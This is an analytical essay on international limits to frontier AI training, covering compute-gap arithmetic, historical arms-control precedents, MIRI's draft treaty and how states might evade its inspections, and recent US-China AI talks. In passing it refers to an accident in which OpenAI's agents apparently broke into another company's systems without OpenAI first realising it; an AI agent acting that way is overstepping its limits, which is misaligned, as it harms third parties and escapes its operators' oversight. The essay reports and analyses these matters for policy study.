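The paper compares a small developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. For both, better chips multiply the compute each dollar buys by 1.4 every year, and better algorithms add a further factor of 2.8. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the leader's about fourteenfold.

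With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader spends roughly 70 times as much. After ten years it has fallen to about 0.09, even though the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting total compute may not be enough to keep frontier abilities from spreading everywhere.

Under the same equations, the small developer needs 1.93 times as long as the leader to reach any given level, so its delay grows even as the gap in quality shrinks. It matches the leader's third-year model after nearly six years, and the leader's tenth-year model after more than 19. If the danger is a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, the delay matters more than the gap in quality. Under these equations, the later the leader reaches that ability, the longer a limit on compute delays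 the small developer from reaching it.

Chip controls are less severe than a fixed budget, because Chinese developers' computing power keeps growing. The formula implies that a country that always had a tenth of the leader's compute would stay about ten months behind, but Epoch measured a lag of four to six months. Chinese developers may be shortening the lag by copying or by using their chips more efficiently, or they may have more computing power than outsiders think.

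The evidence for convergence is also mixed. Among models that cost about the same to run, the paper finds that cheap ones have been catching up with the best. But its evidence on training is inconclusive, and by its rough measure the gap has stayed constant or grown. Epoch's average gap rose from 7 points to 8 between its two studies. That change is too small to settle the matter, but it doesn't support the theory.

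The formula may also be the wrong guide to current models, because it describes how well a model learns to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from their own synthetic data, which are now important sources of progress. They add that a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in ability, and that the gap between rivals who compete directly may keep growing. For example, an attacker whose model is slightly better than the defender's might win most of the time.

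The suggested alternatives to limiting compute include regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. These would be much harder to control than chips, because a researcher can email an algorithm abroad.

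## Agreements between states not to build

The extra year or two that Amodei wants would probably require an agreement between the United States and China, and each government would have to know the other was complying. Three earlier agreements by scientists or states not to build something, on gene splicing, battleships and biological weapons, turned out very differently, mostly because the agreements differed in how easily outsiders could detect a breach and how much a violator could gain.

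### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and splicing in DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses.

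The pause lasted seven months, until about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced it with graded precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab, but still ruled out a few experiments, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them as years passed without an accident.

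Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, and a few people could have done a forbidden experiment unnoticed, but no breach came to light. University scientists gain from an experiment mainly by publishing it first, and publication would have exposed a breach to funders and colleagues. There was also little money at stake, since Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was founded only in 1976.

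The later rules came under more strain because by then several teams were racing to make insulin. In 1977 a University of California team used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a high-security laboratory in Britain to work under the required precautions. Genentech and its partners beat both teams by using synthetic DNA, which was less restricted under the rules.

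*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept limits on research when they face a new threat. That is fair, but the pause lasted seven months and the scientists gave up no sales. Asilomar is a better precedent for a short pause to write safety rules than for a lasting limit on an industry.

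### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start building any for ten years. The treaty named the ships they had to scrap.

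The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provided for no inspectors, but they were hardly needed to count battleships, because each took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch. A ship's size was harder to check. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs, and British dockyard staff found that she was well over the 10,000-ton limit for her type.

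A little extra tonnage gave a navy only a small advantage, and no state could have built a fleet of battleships in secret. A state that cheated would also have needed years to finish its new ships, during which its rivals could build their own, and the United States could afford to build more than anyone. The agreement also saved every government money. Japan spent nearly a third of its budget on its navy in 1921.

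The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so some of the competition shifted to building more cruisers, until a further treaty in 1930 capped the number too. A limit on training compute alone could similarly push AI developers towards better algorithms.

The limit on battleships held for about 14 years. It ended because Japan's naval leaders resented their smaller share. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and in 1937 it began building the roughly 64,000-ton battleship *Yamato* behind screens. The other navies didn't know how big the ship was, but they had known since 1934 that the limits were ending.

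### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The United States had given up its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its programme in secret.

Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation the Soviet government set up in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. It employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used the new genetic techniques to make germs more dangerous. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was building this programme.

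Outsiders could see the buildings but could not tell what they were for, because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible.

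Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

The Soviet Union stood to gain a weapon that its main rival had given up, with little risk of getting caught. Distrust also played a part. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991. The United States had stopped but had no way to convince the Soviet Union, which is how cooperation fails in the payoff game where trust is the obstacle.

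Governments later negotiated a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. It argued that inspectors would expose commercial and military secrets without reliably catching violations. Both objections also apply to AI. A large data centre is hard to hide, but as with a vaccine factory, it is hard to tell whether the work inside breaks the agreement.

### Who would govern an AI treaty

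Proposals for an AI treaty borrow heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to check each country's rules on frontier AI. Only countries that passed could import advanced chips.

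Belfield points out that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each sensitive nuclear good that exporting countries control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. But access to foreign chips is now a weaker reward for China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

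The most detailed draft agreement is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, until researchers can make it safe, which could take decades. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime based on this draft. Barnett also co-wrote the draft, so the two papers are not independent proposals.

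The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its executive council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would run the inspections. The draft includes other countries because a halt by these two alone might gain only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

### How the limits would work

Governments would begin by locating the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Each country would submit a register of the location, type and serial numbers of its chips, and update it every 90 days. It would need approval to move a chip, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors saw it destroyed.

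Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them, which would give them a reason to join.

The draft then limits how much computing a developer can use for training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
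| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, after the developer has disclosed its code and data |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs that use at least a tenth of the computing power in the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 took more than that, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 66 times as much. People could keep using existing models, so companies could still sell those they had already built. Even medium-sized training runs in the United States or China would need to be signed off by an inspector from the other country.

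A cap on compute would not stop progress if researchers kept finding ways to get more from the same amount of compute. The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered sites, and faster AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions. Under the draft, they could sabotage or bomb the data centres as a last resort, and the attacked country would be asked not to retaliate. A nuclear power is unlikely to accept that, even if it has signed the agreement. Scher and colleagues reply that countries may act in self-defence anyway, and that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent.

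### How inspectors would check a data centre

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to easily find a site with 100,000 chips from its size and electricity use, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

Inside a declared site, inspectors would need to distinguish training from ordinary use. They could watch through tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so inspectors could require cables too slow for training. They could also ask the operator what each chip had computed, repeat some of those calculations and compare the results. If these checks did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

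Chips could eventually report their own location and use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that a capable government couldn't easily defeat, and perhaps months for less secure ones. Until then, the agreement would rely on people on site.

Nuclear agreements offer encouraging precedents for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under START I, their 1991 treaty on nuclear weapons, despite deep distrust. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of about 1,400 cameras. But AI chips would be harder to inspect than missiles, because a chip can switch from a permitted task to a banned one in seconds.

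Research would be much harder to check than chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that a secret project that recruited many of them would probably attract attention. Governments would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. In the Soviet case, a defector revealed what satellites had missed, but only after some 15 years.

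The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year of suspicious sites that a country had not declared, with access within 24 hours, but the executive council would have to approve each one by consensus. Read literally, this rule lets the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could block a complaint in the Security Council. Both countries would still have their own spies and satellites, and a veto would look suspicious. But if inspections are meant to reassure a distrustful rival, negotiators should remove this veto.

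### What could defeat the inspectors

A country might hide some of its chips. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A secret site with 1,000 of them could do it in about 12 days, and the chips would cost roughly $31 million. Scher and colleagues aren't sure they could find a site of that size. By the central estimate of smuggling, it would need less than 1 percent of the banned chips that reached China in 2024.

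That would break the cap, but it would not produce a frontier model. The same 1,000 chips would need more than two years to match the training compute of GPT-5. A cheater would need about 10,000 chips to match it in 11 weeks, and a site that large is probably visible. The low cap therefore gives the inspectors a margin for error, as long as dangerous models still need far more compute than the cap allows.

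Distributed training, which spreads the work over many small sites, would reduce that margin. A hundred clusters of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they worked together perfectly, or in five weeks if slow connections wasted four-fifths of their time. The draft bans such networks, but each cluster alone would be legal and exempt from monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making the permitted clusters smaller, or asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers. All of these measures would intrude on more innocent people, and a skilled cheat might disguise the transfers.

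Improvements in training efficiency are a more serious threat because they could make the caps useless without anyone breaking them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model needs 10^24 FLOP today, it would need only 10^22 FLOP, too little to be monitored, in just over four years at the slow rate or about 13 months at the fast rate. The technical body could lower the caps, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore restricts research, although this is its most intrusive measure and the hardest to verify.

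Governments may also refuse to admit foreign inspectors to military data centres. The draft allows more automated checks at sensitive sites, but a rival would reasonably worry most about those sites. Researchers might also find a method that needs few AI chips, or get dangerous results from a permitted model by running it for longer on each problem. Belfield accepts that the case for controlling chips would be much weaker if algorithms or distributed training improved greatly.

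### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Barnett asks whether governments that don't want to restrain AI today could still do so later. He identifies four kinds of obstacles: chips that nobody can track, training methods that get around the caps, dangerous models that already exist, and political conditions that rule out an agreement.

Some of these are easier to undo than others. A government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, and companies can lose political influence. But researchers can't unlearn a more efficient algorithm, and Barnett classes both algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Widely scattered chips and distributed training fall in between.

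He claims that it is easier to prevent a dangerous model than to contain one, because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, while one copy can run on a few. Before training, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres. Once a dangerous model exists, they may have to monitor every small cluster that could run it. If its weights become public, stopping people from using it could be effectively impossible.

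Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because even an honest company could not prove that it had destroyed every copy. If the US government ordered a US company to delete a model, Chinese inspectors could watch staff wipe the drives, but they couldn't be sure that nobody had saved a version a month earlier. Training routinely creates many copies, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

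This is a strong argument about the cost of enforcement, but a weaker one about the total burden of each policy. A ban on training also sacrifices the benefits of all the models that would have been safe, whereas governments need containment only if a dangerous model appears. Scher and colleagues list their treaty's drawbacks, which include forgoing useful AI abilities, giving up the American lead and causing losses in financial markets. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies accepting these. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million could accept everything Barnett writes about inspections and still reject the ban.

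Dangers that depend on scale may also be easier to contain than Barnett suggests. A terrorist might need only one copy of a model to get help with a biological weapon. But a company that wanted to run thousands of copies for AI research would still need a large data centre, which inspectors could monitor.

A dangerous model may already exist under Barnett's definition, which includes any model that can substantially help to develop a catastrophic one. The draft treaty lets people run existing models, partly because those of August 2025 didn't seem capable of this. Since then, METR has found evidence that AI is speeding up development at Anthropic. A treaty signed now might have to make governments monitor how companies use their current models, something Barnett wants governments to avoid.

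Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. Because of that uncertainty, someone could issue the same warning every year and nobody could refute it. But several of his recommendations impose a small enough burden to be justified anyway. He wants governments to track chips, fit new ones with location checks, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. He also recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are.

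### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They announced this at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. Officials from both countries had held talks in New York on early warnings of AI threats before the visit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

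Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought steps like the safety channel could stop problems from escalating. The governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

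In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel could help in an accident like the one at Hugging Face. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But the caller would have to know what had happened, and OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were responsible.

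After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. This limits how AI is used, and it is hard to check, because an officer who approves a computer's recommendation within seconds would still count as involved. Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips.

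Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. They had been negotiating the ban for years, though, and it left out underground tests because those were hard to detect. The two countries didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The AI talks have not yet covered limits. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

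### China's position

Chinese official statements favour dialogue and human control but don't propose a cap on training. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes the September agreement in nearly the same terms as the White House did. Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson said a few days later that China was willing to continue the talks.

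The fullest statement of principle is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government published in October 2023. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for systems to test and grade its risks. It also says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposes using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the supply chain. That objection is plainly aimed at American export controls. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with its headquarters in Shanghai.

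These principles allow some kinds of agreement. Japan left the naval treaty partly because it had to accept a smaller fleet than its rivals. A cap on each training run would at least apply equally to the United States and China, while a freeze on the number of chips would preserve the American advantage. But China's government may see any cap as an attempt to stop it from catching up, particularly while the United States restricts its access to chips. It also has to consider its own companies, several of which have trained models above MIRI's proposed limit.

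A government's statements of principle are weak evidence that it would sign an agreement, and weaker evidence that it would comply with one. The Soviet Union publicly supported the ban on biological weapons while secretly developing them. The willingness of China and the United States to admit inspectors to their data centres would be much better evidence.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

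On November 9, six governments, including those of France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

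A company can therefore keep every promise in the Paris Call and still train as large a model as it likes. The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter more than those of most of the governments, because they have frontier models to test. But both companies had already agreed to give outside evaluators access.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN General Assembly had already created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue in August 2025. Those bodies can advise governments but can't inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

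Guterres can't impose a framework either. The United States and China both have vetoes in the Security Council, and in September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. China is more welcoming to a UN role, but it has not offered to open its data centres. A year is also very little time. The United States and the Soviet Union already knew how to count missiles, and they still negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed START I.
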